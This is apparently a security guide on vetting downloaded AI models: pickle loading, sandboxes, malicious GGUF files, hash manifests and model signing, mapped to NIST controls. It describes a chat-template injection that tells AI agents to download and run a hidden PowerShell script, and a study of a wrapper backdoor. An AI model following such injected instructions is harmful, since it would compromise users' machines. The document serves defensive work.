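Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader doesn't permit. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function, so users who follow its documentation lose the protection without choosing to.

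A flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, became public in April 2025. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even if the user had chosen weights-only loading. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The loader's perfect score against the 84 malicious models is consistent with this, because a test with existing malware is unlikely to reveal a new flaw in the loader.

A security plan that relies on weights-only loading should specify a minimum PyTorch version and require a check that none of the organization's other libraries turn the restriction off.

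### PickleBall

A single list of permitted functions has to serve every kind of model. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list for each library:

1. It takes the library's source code and the Python class that a model should belong to.
2. It works out which other classes an object of that class can contain, then repeats the process for each of those.
3. It produces one list of things the file may import and a much shorter list of things it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.
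4. During loading, it blocks any call that isn't on the second list. If the file imports something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder, which raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

The placeholders let a model load even if PickleBall missed something unimportant, such as a record of the training settings. The team checked that models loaded this way gave the same results as with ordinary loading.

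PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 legitimate models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only loader. The averages hide large differences between libraries:

| Library | Models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
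| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

An organization that uses only the eleven libraries in the last row would gain no compatibility from PickleBall, since PyTorch's own loader already accepts those models. One that uses Flair would benefit a great deal. YOLO users would still lose most of their models, largely because the files use inconsistent names for the same code, a problem that can probably be fixed.

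PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models under every library's list of permitted functions. None of the models targeted PickleBall. 82 came from earlier work with scanners, and Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to evade scanners. An attacker who knew the list might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions. The researchers knew of no such attack but couldn't rule one out, so the result is good evidence that PickleBall stops current malware but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it.

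PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create the lists for a library and added 1.75% to the median loading time. That increase is relative to a slower version of Python's pickle loader, so the increase over normal use may be larger. Five of the 16 libraries also needed manual edits to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them. Somebody has to create new lists when a library changes, so PickleBall is more practical for a few important libraries than for everything on a hub.

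### Loading in a sandbox

The weakest option is to let the file run its code and limit the damage by loading it in its own virtual machine or container, with no outside network access, no passwords or access keys, and only the files the model needs. A virtual machine protects better than a container because containers share the host's operating system kernel.

The sandbox has to stay in place as long as the model is in use. A payload usually runs during loading, but it can also plant code that runs later in the loaded model. Even without network access, a payload could read every user request and change every answer. This option is therefore a poor choice for a model that handles sensitive data.

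A sandbox run that shows no malicious behavior is also weak evidence that a model is harmless, because malware that detects a sandbox can wait to act. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the program installed by the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines and sandboxes.

### Flaws in other loaders

A file format without instructions can still be unsafe if the program that reads it has a flaw. JFrog describes such a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models. In versions before 0.2.72, a malicious chat template could run Python code when the model loaded (CVE-2024-34359). Other GGUF software, such as Ollama, didn't have the flaw.

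llama.cpp, the program for which GGUF was designed, has had problems of a different kind. kpanuragh, in *llama.cpp GGUF loader*, published deliberately malformed files that trigger memory-safety bugs when llama.cpp loads them. Such a bug makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. The result is often just a crash, but in the worst cases an attacker can use the bug to run code.

It's worth limiting the loading process's permissions even if the organization accepts only safe formats. The organization should also patch the loading software promptly under SI-2, the control on fixing flaws.

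### The rest of the repository

A repository can be unsafe even if its weights are safe, because a system may load several other files with them. Custom Python files can run any code if the user permits it. The configuration flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) let an attacker run code without that permission, whatever format the weights were in.

A format in a repository's name doesn't show that the repository is safe either. Five of the six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter had "GGUF" in their names, but a Python script delivered the malware. HiddenLayer's advice was for people who had cloned a repository and run one of its scripts, and a rule about weight formats would not have protected them.

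An organization can reduce these risks by downloading only the files it needs and leaving `trust_remote_code` off. If a model needs custom code, the organization should review that code as it would any other software and keep the approved copy in-house.

Chat templates are harder to deal with because most language models need one. A template is a small program written in Jinja, a language for generating text, and the instructions it inserts never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, publicised the risk of hidden instructions in July 2025. It had already told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. By Pillar's account, neither company treated the problem as a vulnerability in its platform, leaving users to vet the models.

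Pillar Security also found that a hub page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one, so a reviewer has to read the downloaded template itself. This is fairly easy with safetensors because the template is normally in a separate text file. GGUF keeps everything in one file, which NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* praises, but a reviewer then has to extract the template from a file of several gigabytes.

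Most templates shouldn't need a full review. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports that Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, roughly 88% of them in GGUF, but only about 2,600 had distinct chat templates. The reviewer can compare a template with the original developer's and read it closely only if the two differ.

### The November 2026 GGUF case

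On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes research under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The repositories belonged to two accounts, `Mir2k` and `timdedid`, and all five offered models advertised as having few or no restrictions.

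Five in 226,310 is about one GGUF repository in 45,000. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so the figure doesn't include models trained to misbehave.

In the `Mir2k` campaign, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, the attacker put an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last tensor in GGUF files. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the tensors at the positions listed at the start of the file and ignore anything after the last one, so the models still worked normally.

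| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November | `Mir2k` creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon |
| 22 and 24 November | It uploads two models with the hidden program and harmless chat templates |
| 26 November | It replaces both templates twice |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| 29 November | All five repositories are disabled, but a copy of one `timdedid` model is still on Ollama |

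The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. The malware ran only if the user copied that line into PowerShell on a Windows machine, not when the user loaded the model or chatted with it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the line then searched the user's folders for the largest GGUF file, extracted the malware from the end of that file and started it. The malware could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the screen, and mine cryptocurrency.

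The three `timdedid` models targeted AI agents and contained no hidden program. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script from the web and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to use PowerShell. In that case, the user might see nothing unusual. Nobody knows what the script did, because Düzgün could not obtain it.

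The number of infected machines is also unknown. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text acknowledges that the number of downloads isn't the number of people affected. Some of the `Mir2k` downloads were made before 26 November, while the templates were still harmless. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, puts the total at 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the repositories, but wrongly describes the first uploads as clean, when they already contained the program and lacked only the trigger. The copy on Ollama had 173 downloads when KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) checked it, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

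Scanning would probably not have helped. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the files. One copy of the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The other had about half a megabyte of filler after it, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many GGUF models are larger.

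A safetensors-only rule under SI-10(5) would have kept out these five repositories, but not the method. The same template works with a safetensors model, and the `timdedid` attack shows that the malware doesn't need to be in the model file at all. These measures deal with the method more directly:

- The organization can supply its own reviewed template. In llama.cpp, the option `--chat-template-file` replaces the one in the file, which would have removed the trigger in both campaigns.
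- A properly enforced list of authorized programs under CM-7(5) would have blocked the extracted program even if an employee had pasted the command.
- Under CM-7, the organization can withhold PowerShell and similar tools from agents that don't need them, and run the others on a machine with no valuable data.

Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a free tool that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files and can rebuild a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick, which hadn't tested the tool, recommended reading its code first and running it in isolation. An organization that can obtain the developer's original safetensors files could also make its own GGUF copy.

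## Checking model weights against known hashes (SI-7)

Scanning and safe loading help an organization decide whether to accept a set of model files. SI-7 covers checking that the system still has those same files later. For example, an organization that approved one of the `Mir2k` GGUF models on 25 November and downloaded it again two days later would have received a different chat template. Comparing hashes would have revealed the change.

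### What SI-7 and SI-7(1) require

Clause (a) of SI-7 covers detecting unauthorized changes to listed items, and clause (b) covers the actions to take in response. SI-7(1) requires checking the integrity of listed items at startup, at listed transitional states or security-relevant events, at a chosen frequency, or at some combination of these.

FedRAMP assigns no values for these blanks. These entries would suit a downloaded model:

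| Blank | Suggested entry |
|---|---|
| SI-7(a), items covered | Every file that the system loads for each approved model, plus the manifest |
| SI-7(b), actions | Refuse to load the model, keep the altered file as evidence, and alert the system owner and the incident response team |
| SI-7(1), items checked | The same list as in SI-7(a) |
| SI-7(1), times | At startup; when a model arrives, enters the internal registry or loads; and monthly for stored copies |

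An organization that fills in the first blank in SI-7 from the examples in the control's discussion would probably leave out models. NIST gives operating systems, middleware and applications as examples of software, and personal data and security metadata as examples of information.

In NIST's examples, "at startup" refers to system startup. A server can load a new model without restarting, so the entry should name model loading as a separate event. NIST counts the identification of new threats as a security-relevant event, so news of a hijacked publisher account is a good reason for an extra check.

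myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* lists integrity checks for Defense Department cloud systems at security-relevant events and at least monthly. A monthly check alone would be weak protection for a model in use, since an altered file could run for almost a month before anyone noticed.

Some organizations inherit part of a control from the company that hosts their system. The DoD guide notes that a model may inherit controls from the AI system's infrastructure in this way. For SI-7, the organization should check what the host verifies. A host can check its own operating system files, but it normally cannot know which model files its customer approved.

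### Files to include besides the weights

Changing a separate template or settings file doesn't affect the hash of any weights file, so the list should also include the configuration files, the weights index, the tokenizer files, the chat template and any Python files that the system runs.

Download tools may not check the hashes of small files such as `config.json`. GitHub's *fix(model): skip sha256 check for non-LFS files in manifest pull* describes a tool whose manifest had an empty hash field for these files. The tool compared each file's real hash with the empty field, so the check always failed. The developers fixed this by checking only the file's size, or nothing if the size was also unknown.

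A size check catches an incomplete download but is poor protection against tampering. Changing a temperature setting from 0.2 to 1.9 makes a model's answers much more random but doesn't change the size of the file that stores it. Further training can also change every weight in a safetensors file without changing the file's size, because the number of weights stays the same.

The check should also fail if the folder contains files that aren't in the manifest. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that frameworks sometimes look for optional files, such as additional tokenizer files. If somebody adds one to the folder, the framework may load it even though every file in the manifest still matches its hash.

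### How Hugging Face identifies revisions and files

Hugging Face repositories use Git, which gives each saved state, or commit, a 40-character identifier. The download command described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* downloads the newest commit on the `main` branch by default, but its `--revision` option accepts another branch, a tag or a commit identifier.

A publisher can delete a tag such as `v1.0` and create another with the same name at a different commit, so the organization should pin the full commit identifier.

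The organization should also check that the commit belongs to the main branch's history. People without write access can propose changes to a repository, and users can download the proposed files under the repository's own name by specifying a revision such as `refs/pr/5`. A proposal's commit identifier looks like any other, so an engineer could mistakenly pin a stranger's files in a genuine publisher's repository.

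Git would become slow if it stored the weights directly. Instead, the repository contains a small pointer file for each large file, and the contents are in separate storage. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the large file's SHA-256 hash and its size. Xet, the hub's current storage system, adds a hash of its own. A user may therefore encounter four kinds of identifier:

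| Identifier | Length in characters | Algorithm | Approved for detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier | 40 | SHA-1 | No |
| Git hash of a small file | 40 | SHA-1 | No |
| SHA-256 of a large file | 64 | SHA-256 | Yes |
| Xet hash of a large file | 64 | BLAKE3 | No |

NIST allows federal agencies to use the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and the fixed-length SHA-3 functions wherever they need a secure hash. It tells them to stop using SHA-1 where security depends on collision resistance, meaning nobody can produce two different files with the same hash. NIST hasn't approved BLAKE3, but that doesn't mean anybody has found a weakness in it.

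With SHA-1, an attacker could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one approved, and substitute the other later. Matching the hash of a file that somebody else wrote is much harder. A commit identifier is therefore still a good way to specify which revision to download, but the integrity check needs a stronger hash.

The hub's SHA-256 values cover only the large files, usually the weights. For small files, hfutils, a toolkit for working with the hub, compares Git's SHA-1 hash instead. Git puts the word "blob" and the file's size before the contents before hashing, so an ordinary SHA-1 tool produces a different hash for the same file. The organization has to compute SHA-256 values for the configuration, tokenizer and template files itself.

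### The manifest procedure

1. **Pin the revision.** Choose a commit from the main branch and record its full identifier with the repository's name.
2. **Download to quarantine.** Fetch that commit into a folder that no production system can read.
3. **Compute SHA-256 for every file.** Record each file's path, size and hash in the manifest.
4. **Compare with a value obtained by another route.** Record where each reference value came from and which files have none.
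5. **Store the manifest where the serving system cannot write.** Compute a hash of the manifest as well and put it in the approval record.
6. **Check again on promotion.** After copying the approved files to the internal registry, hash the copies and compare them with the manifest.
7. **Check again at load.** The serving system hashes its own copy and refuses to load the model if anything is changed, missing or extra.

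For step 2, `hf download` has a dry-run option that lists the files before downloading them. Hugging Face's example for GPT-2, a small, old language model, lists 26 files, of which 11 still need downloading, totaling 5.6 GB. The safetensors weights are only about 0.5 GB of that, and most of the rest is the same model in other formats. Leaving out those formats shortens the manifest.

By default, Hugging Face's software stores the real files under their hashes and fills each revision's folder with links to them. In step 3, a script that ignores links could therefore produce an empty manifest, and a later check against it might report no errors because it has nothing to compare. Downloading to an ordinary folder with `--local-dir` avoids this, but it creates a `.cache/huggingface` folder for the tool's records, which the organization should remove before making the manifest.

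Step 5 matters because an attacker who can write to both the model and its manifest can replace a file and update its hash to match. The discussion of SI-14(1), a control enhancement on refreshing systems from trusted sources, gives write-once, read-only media and offline secure storage as examples. Either would suit a manifest, though a separate server that the serving system can read but not change is usually more convenient.

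Hugging Face also has a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares local files with the hub's checksums. It is useful immediately after a download, with two precautions:

- By default, the command only warns about missing or extra files. An automated process that looks only for an error code could accept a folder with an added Python file, so it should use the options `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`.
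- The user should give the pinned revision. Otherwise the command checks against `main`, and an approved older copy may fail because the publisher has released an update.

This command can't replace the organization's own manifest for SI-7, because if an employee downloads an unapproved update, the new files will still match the hub.

### Finding a reference value by another route

SC-37, on out-of-band channels, covers sending specified items by a route separate from normal traffic. NIST's examples include physically separate networks and the postal service. Likewise, a reference hash is more useful if an attacker who altered the file would also have to compromise a separate system to alter the hash.

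| Source of the reference hash | What a match shows |
|---|---|
| The hub page that offers the file | The download is faithful to the hub's copy |
| A second download over a different network | Nobody altered the file on just one of the two routes |
| The developer's own website | An attacker would have had to change both the website and the hub |
| Another organization's record from an earlier date | The file hasn't changed since that date |
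| A signed manifest from the developer | The holder of the signing key vouched for these files |

Many developers don't publish hashes outside the hub. In its discussion of SI-7(12), which requires integrity checks on user-installed software, NIST tells organizations to consider whether trustworthy checksums are available from developers and vendors. If none are available, the manifest should record that the only reference hash came from the hub, so that nobody later mistakes the check for independent confirmation.

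### How long hashing takes

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in two bytes.

- Size: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- One worker at 1 GB per second: 140 ÷ 1 = 140 seconds
- Seven workers at 1 GB per second each: 140 ÷ 7 = 20 seconds

The last figure assumes that the workers have equal shares and that the storage can supply 7 GB per second in total. Changing either assumption gives a different time:

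| Arrangement | Time |
|---|---|
| Seven equal files, seven workers, storage at 7 GB per second | 20 seconds |
| Seven equal files, seven workers, storage at 2 GB per second | 70 seconds |
| Three equal files, seven workers, storage at 7 GB per second | 47 seconds |
| One file, seven workers, storage at 7 GB per second | 140 seconds |

Extra workers don't speed up hashing a single file because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one. A processor without SHA-256 instructions may hash less than 1 GB per second, so the organization should measure the speed on its own machines.

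A delay of one or two minutes is acceptable for most services, especially since loading 140 GB also takes time. The delay matters more when many servers start together. If 50 servers read the model from shared storage that supplies 10 GB per second, reading the total of 7,000 GB takes about 12 minutes. Each server could instead hash the data while copying it to a local disk, which avoids a second read from shared storage. The server would then need to protect the local copy from changes until it loads the model.

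### Tree hashing

Tree hashing lets several workers check one large file. In a simple version, the organization divides a 140 GB file into 140 pieces of 1 GB, computes the SHA-256 hash of each piece, and then hashes the list of 140 results. The final value, called the root, depends on every byte of the file. Seven workers can hash 20 pieces each, and if the check fails, the list shows which piece changed.

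The root also depends on how the organization divides the file. Pieces of 2 GB would give a different root for identical contents, so the manifest must record the piece size and the method. An ordinary SHA-256 of the whole file is worth recording alongside the root because it is easier to compare with other people's values.

If a model is split into several files, its manifest works as a two-level hash tree. The manifest contains the hash of each file, and the manifest's own hash represents the whole model. An approval record needs to include only the manifest's hash, provided that somebody keeps the manifest.

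Xet uses a more elaborate tree. Denis (2025), in *XET*, describes how it identifies a file:

1. It divides the file into chunks of about 64 KiB, choosing the boundaries from the content so that a small edit doesn't move all the later ones.
2. It computes a BLAKE3 hash for each chunk.
3. It combines neighbouring hashes in groups of up to nine, and repeats this until only one hash remains.
4. It hashes that value once more to produce the file's hash.

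A 140 GB model has roughly two million chunks. Splitting files this way mainly saves storage and network traffic, because an upload can skip chunks that the hub already has. IETF's *XET* (2026), a newer draft of the same specification, still uses BLAKE3, so an agency that needs an approved algorithm can't rely on the Xet hash. The specification also recommends but doesn't require that download software verify hashes. Xet hashes have 64 characters, like SHA-256 values, so an engineer could easily copy the wrong one into a manifest.

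### When checking only at download leaves a gap

A check at download can't detect later changes. An attacker could use an administrator's stolen account to alter the registry, or a copy to another server could fail partway. Someone using ordinary tools can also change an approved folder by accident. For example, if somebody repeats a `--local-dir` download without pinning a revision, Hugging Face's tool replaces any files that have changed on the hub.

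Checking the hash at load covers these cases but leaves a short gap. If a program hashes a file and then opens it again to load it, an attacker with write access could replace the file in between. The organization can prevent this by making the folder read-only to every process that might run at that time, or by having the program load the same bytes it hashed.

File hashes also don't cover a model once it is in memory. A server might load a model correctly and then run for three months. If malware altered the copy in memory during that time, monthly checks of the files on disk would still pass. Restarting the server regularly from verified files limits how long such a change can last. SI-14 (non-persistence) covers this practice, but no FedRAMP class includes it.

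### What a matching hash can't prove

The hub computes its hash from whatever the uploader provides, so a malicious file has a correct hash too. If the reference hash comes from the same page as the file, a match proves only that the file was not altered during download.

When an organization first downloads a model, it has no earlier copy to compare it with. If it takes its reference hash from that download, every later check will pass even if the file was harmful on arrival. A hash obtained through a separate channel helps, as does a record from somebody who downloaded the same revision earlier. Without either, approval has to depend on the publisher review, the scans and the behavioural tests. Under the DoD guide, system owners document deviations from their controls in the security plan and track any unmitigated risk until they close it. This is a sensible way to handle a missing reference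 hash for an important model.

Converting or compressing a model also changes its hashes, so they no longer match the developer's. For example, storing the 70-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter reduces it from 140 GB to about 35 GB. Even saving the same numbers in a different order, or splitting them across a different number of files, changes the hashes of the affected files. The organization should verify the original files before converting them, then create a new manifest that links the converted files to the originals.

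If a conversion changes only the format, as from pickle to safetensors, the organization can still compare the values in the two files tensor by tensor on the isolated conversion machine. Compression changes the values, but repeating it with the same software and settings may produce an identical file, though not every tool guarantees this.

### Handling a mismatch

Most mismatches probably have innocent causes, but the response shouldn't assume one. The pattern of the failure often helps to identify the cause:

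| What the check shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A file is smaller than expected | An interrupted download or a full disk | Fix the cause and download the same revision again |
| One file has the right size but the wrong hash | Corruption or tampering | Isolate the file, compare it with a fresh copy and open an incident |
| Several files changed after a new download | An unpinned revision | Restore the approved copy and review the update as a new model |
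| All the weights differ but the small files match | Different precision, a conversion or further training | Find out who made the files and hold them until the origin is clear |
| An unlisted file is present | A tool's own records or an added file | Identify it before allowing the model to load |
| The hub's 64-character value never matches | Somebody copied the Xet hash | Use the SHA-256 value from the same file's pointer |
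| The hub no longer has the pinned revision | The publisher or the hub removed it | Keep using the stored copy while finding out why |

A full disk is a fairly ordinary cause of an incomplete download. *OSError* describes how the Hugging Face user superbigtree was downloading Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's very large language model, when the tool reported that a file that should have been about 4.8 GB was only 1.3 GB. The error message recommended forcing a new download, but this would have failed again because the disk was full.

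Some tools also make it too easy to dismiss a mismatch. One example is mold, a model downloader whose source code is on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software. When a hash doesn't match, mold deletes the file and tells the user to download it again. It also suggests using `--skip-verify` if the file was "intentionally updated" on Hugging Face.

That would be a poor response to an SI-7 alert. Deleting the file destroys evidence, and the user may be unable to tell whether the publisher or an attacker made the update. An organization should disable such options on its production systems and review the new version as it would any other model. Under SI-7(7), which applies in FedRAMP's classes C and D, it must also make detection of listed unauthorized changes part of its incident response, so that list should include changes to model files. Automated responses, such as shutting the system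 down, need separate planning because a false alarm could interrupt a service.

SI-6, which is also in classes C and D, requires an organization to verify that listed security functions work correctly. If the list includes the hash check, a tester can make three copies of an approved model, then change one byte in the first, remove a file from the second, and add an unlisted file to the third. The system should refuse all three copies and send an alert each time. The tester should make at least one of the changes in a small file other than the weights, since a check that covers only the weights would miss it.

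## Signatures and records of origin

A signature adds the publisher's identity to a hash check. An attacker who takes over a hub page can replace a model and the hashes beside it, but can't sign the replacement as the developer without the developer's key or account.

Google (2025) maps the points at which an attacker could compromise a model, from training to use, and expects signing to protect most of them. Signing protects a model only from then on, so if an attacker has already poisoned the training data, the developer will sign a harmful model without knowing it.

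### The controls that involve signatures

| Control | What it requires | What could satisfy it for a model |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7(6) | Cryptographic mechanisms that detect unauthorized changes | A well-protected manifest of SHA-256 hashes, or a signed manifest |
| SI-7(15) | Cryptographic authentication of listed software and firmware before installation | A signature check before the model enters the internal registry |
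| CM-14 | No installation of listed software and firmware without a signature from an approved certificate | A registry that rejects models without such a signature |
| SR-4 | Valid provenance for listed components and their data, which the organization documents, monitors and maintains | A record of where the model came from and who changed it |
| SR-4(3) | Chosen controls to validate that a component is genuine and unaltered | A signature check against the expected publisher |

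SI-7(6) is the only one of the first three that an organization could meet without signatures. CM-14 is similar to SI-7(15) but stricter. STIG Viewer's *Code Authentication* gives digital signatures as an example of what SI-7(15) includes. The CM-14 statement in Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components* requires both a signature and a certificate that the organization recognizes and approves. A bare key has no certificate, so it doesn't fit CM-14's wording.

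Both controls apply to weights only if the organization includes weights on its list of software and firmware. myctrl.tools' *Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* shows an older FedRAMP value for SI-7(15) that covers all software and firmware inside the system's boundary, but this would still leave unclear whether weights count as software.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops the main tool for signing models. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the signature format two months later. The process has five steps:

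1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest. By default it skips files that belong to Git.
2. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, and signs the statement.
3. It saves the statement, the signature and the certificate or other material for checking them in one separate file, such as `model.sig`. The model's own files don't change.
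4. The user gives the tool the downloaded model, the signature file and the expected signer. The tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from that signer.
5. The tool hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the signed manifest.

The publisher can sign in several ways, and each requires the user to know something different in advance:

| Method | What the publisher signs with | What the user must already know |
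|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key, which can stay inside a hardware device | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key with a certificate, from the publisher's own certificate authority or self-signed | The certificate to trust |
| Short-lived identity | An account or an automated process that Sigstore recognizes | The exact identity and the company that vouches for it |

Sigstore is an open-source signing service that does not require publishers to guard a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then ties a certificate to that account and makes the certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The tool records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate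 expires.

The log also lets a company detect misuse, such as a rogue employee signing a model in its name, but only if someone checks the entries. Until the publisher notices, a signature made from a stolen account looks the same as a legitimate one. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to monitor the log for their own identities.

An agency should also check that the manifest uses SHA-256, because the signing tool includes a BLAKE3 library too.

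### Verification needs an expected signer

Anyone with a Google account can sign a model. If the attackers behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` had signed it with a throwaway account, the signature would have been valid, the public log would have contained an entry for it, and every hash would have matched. Verification would have failed only if the user had specified OpenAI as the required signer.

This is why the signing library has a default method for signing but none for verifying, where Sigstore says "there are no sensible defaults." *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), likewise has the user decide whether to trust an identity before checking its signature. If a signer's claim later proves false, the user can trust that identity less.

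As with a reference hash, the organization should take the signer's expected identity from the developer's website, not from the model's hub page, and keep it with the approval record. Self-signed certificates are especially risky because an attacker can create one in any company's name.

The identity should also be as specific as possible. When an automated process on GitHub signs a model, the identity includes the repository, workflow file and branch. Accepting signatures only from that workflow is safer than accepting any signature from the same company.

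A valid signature from the right publisher does not guarantee that a model is the right version. An attacker could replace a developer's newest model with an older one that has a known flaw, together with its genuine signature, and the signature check would pass. The organization also has to compare the model's manifest with the manifest for the version it approved.

### Who signs models today

Of the signing programmes that large hubs have described publicly, NVIDIA's is the most complete. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major hub to offer signing. An NVIDIA white paper, however, describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. Each version is therefore worth checking for a "Signed" badge, which appears on its page if a signature exists.

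NVIDIA also signs other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches what Meta released. For SR-4(3), an organization would have to either accept NVIDIA as the source or compare the files with Meta's.

The same guide covers NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models. NIM automatically checks its downloads against checksums, but the user has to verify the signature separately. To do so, the user finds the exact model version inside the NIM package, downloads that version and its signature to a new folder, fetches NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification tool. This verifies only the new copy, so an organization should either serve that copy or compare its hashes with those of the copy NIM loaded.

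IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. The October 2025 release of the signing package was labeled "Alpha", and PyPI (2026) lists a Red Hat version from April 2026 as a "Tech Preview".

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face or Kaggle, so the share of models that are signed on the largest hubs is unknown. Sigstore designed its library so that hubs could verify signatures at upload or sign unsigned models themselves. A hub's signature would protect the file from upload onward, but it would not come from the developer.

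An organization can sign unsigned models itself. After a model passes the review, the approval team signs the manifest with the organization's certificate, and the serving systems reject anything without that signature. This fits CM-14 well because the control requires a certificate that the organization approves, which need not be the developer's. It doesn't satisfy SR-4(3), since the organization's signature can't show that the model was genuine when it arrived.

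Signing through the public log would reveal when the organization's account signs something. An organization applying SR-7 to hide this activity from attackers can use the tool with a private Sigstore service instead.

### Sentry: verifying a model on the GPU

Checking a signature takes very little time, but hashing the model can take much longer. The usual tools hash files on the CPU, while most large models run on GPUs. Some systems load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, so a CPU-based check would need an extra copy of the weights.

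Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the check to the GPU. Their software loads the weights first and then hashes them where they are:

1. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of blocks at once.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, as in the tree hashing described earlier.
3. It compares the result with the signed value and verifies the signature, also on the GPU.

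A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous block, hash each layer separately, or read them in place. Reading in place was the fastest method in most tests. It needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, compared with 8,623 MB for copying.

The in-place method hashed models 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3. Gains with SHA-256 were much smaller, 1.1 to 30 times across the three methods on the main test machine, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Signing a whole model added about 9 milliseconds.

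Sentry would narrow the gap between checking a file and loading it, because it hashes the weights already in memory. But it runs only on NVIDIA hardware, and the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, so the results may not carry over to a model forty times that size. Its tree hash doesn't match an ordinary SHA-256 value, so the publisher or the organization has to sign the model with Sentry first. Sentry checks only the weights, so templates and configuration files need a separate check.

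### Signing only some of the files

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when the signature doesn't cover everything that shapes the model's answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights alone and changed the wrapper (the code and templates around a model) and a configuration file that the wrapper reads.

The altered wrapper contained a hidden marker. The configuration file contained two values, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other a hash of the wrapper's text. Each time the model answered, the wrapper recomputed both values and changed the answer only if both matched, for instance by adding a banner. Neither file contained the whole condition, so a reviewer who read only one of them could easily miss it.

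The team ran the attack on 15 models and tested defences on five of them in the main experiment:

| Defence | Share of attempts in which the changed answer got through |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspecting the configuration file | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which flags suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Signing the model but not the wrapper or configuration | 75–82% |

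Partial signing probably didn't cause the drop in the last row, because a signature on the weights can't stop a wrapper from running. The hidden condition worked every time, and the team attributes rates below 100% to how it displayed, parsed and filtered the answers.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the change. On six of the seven test sets, the model's score moved by less than two percentage points. The exception was image captioning, where the banner became part of the caption and lowered the score. The score recovered fully once the team removed the banner.

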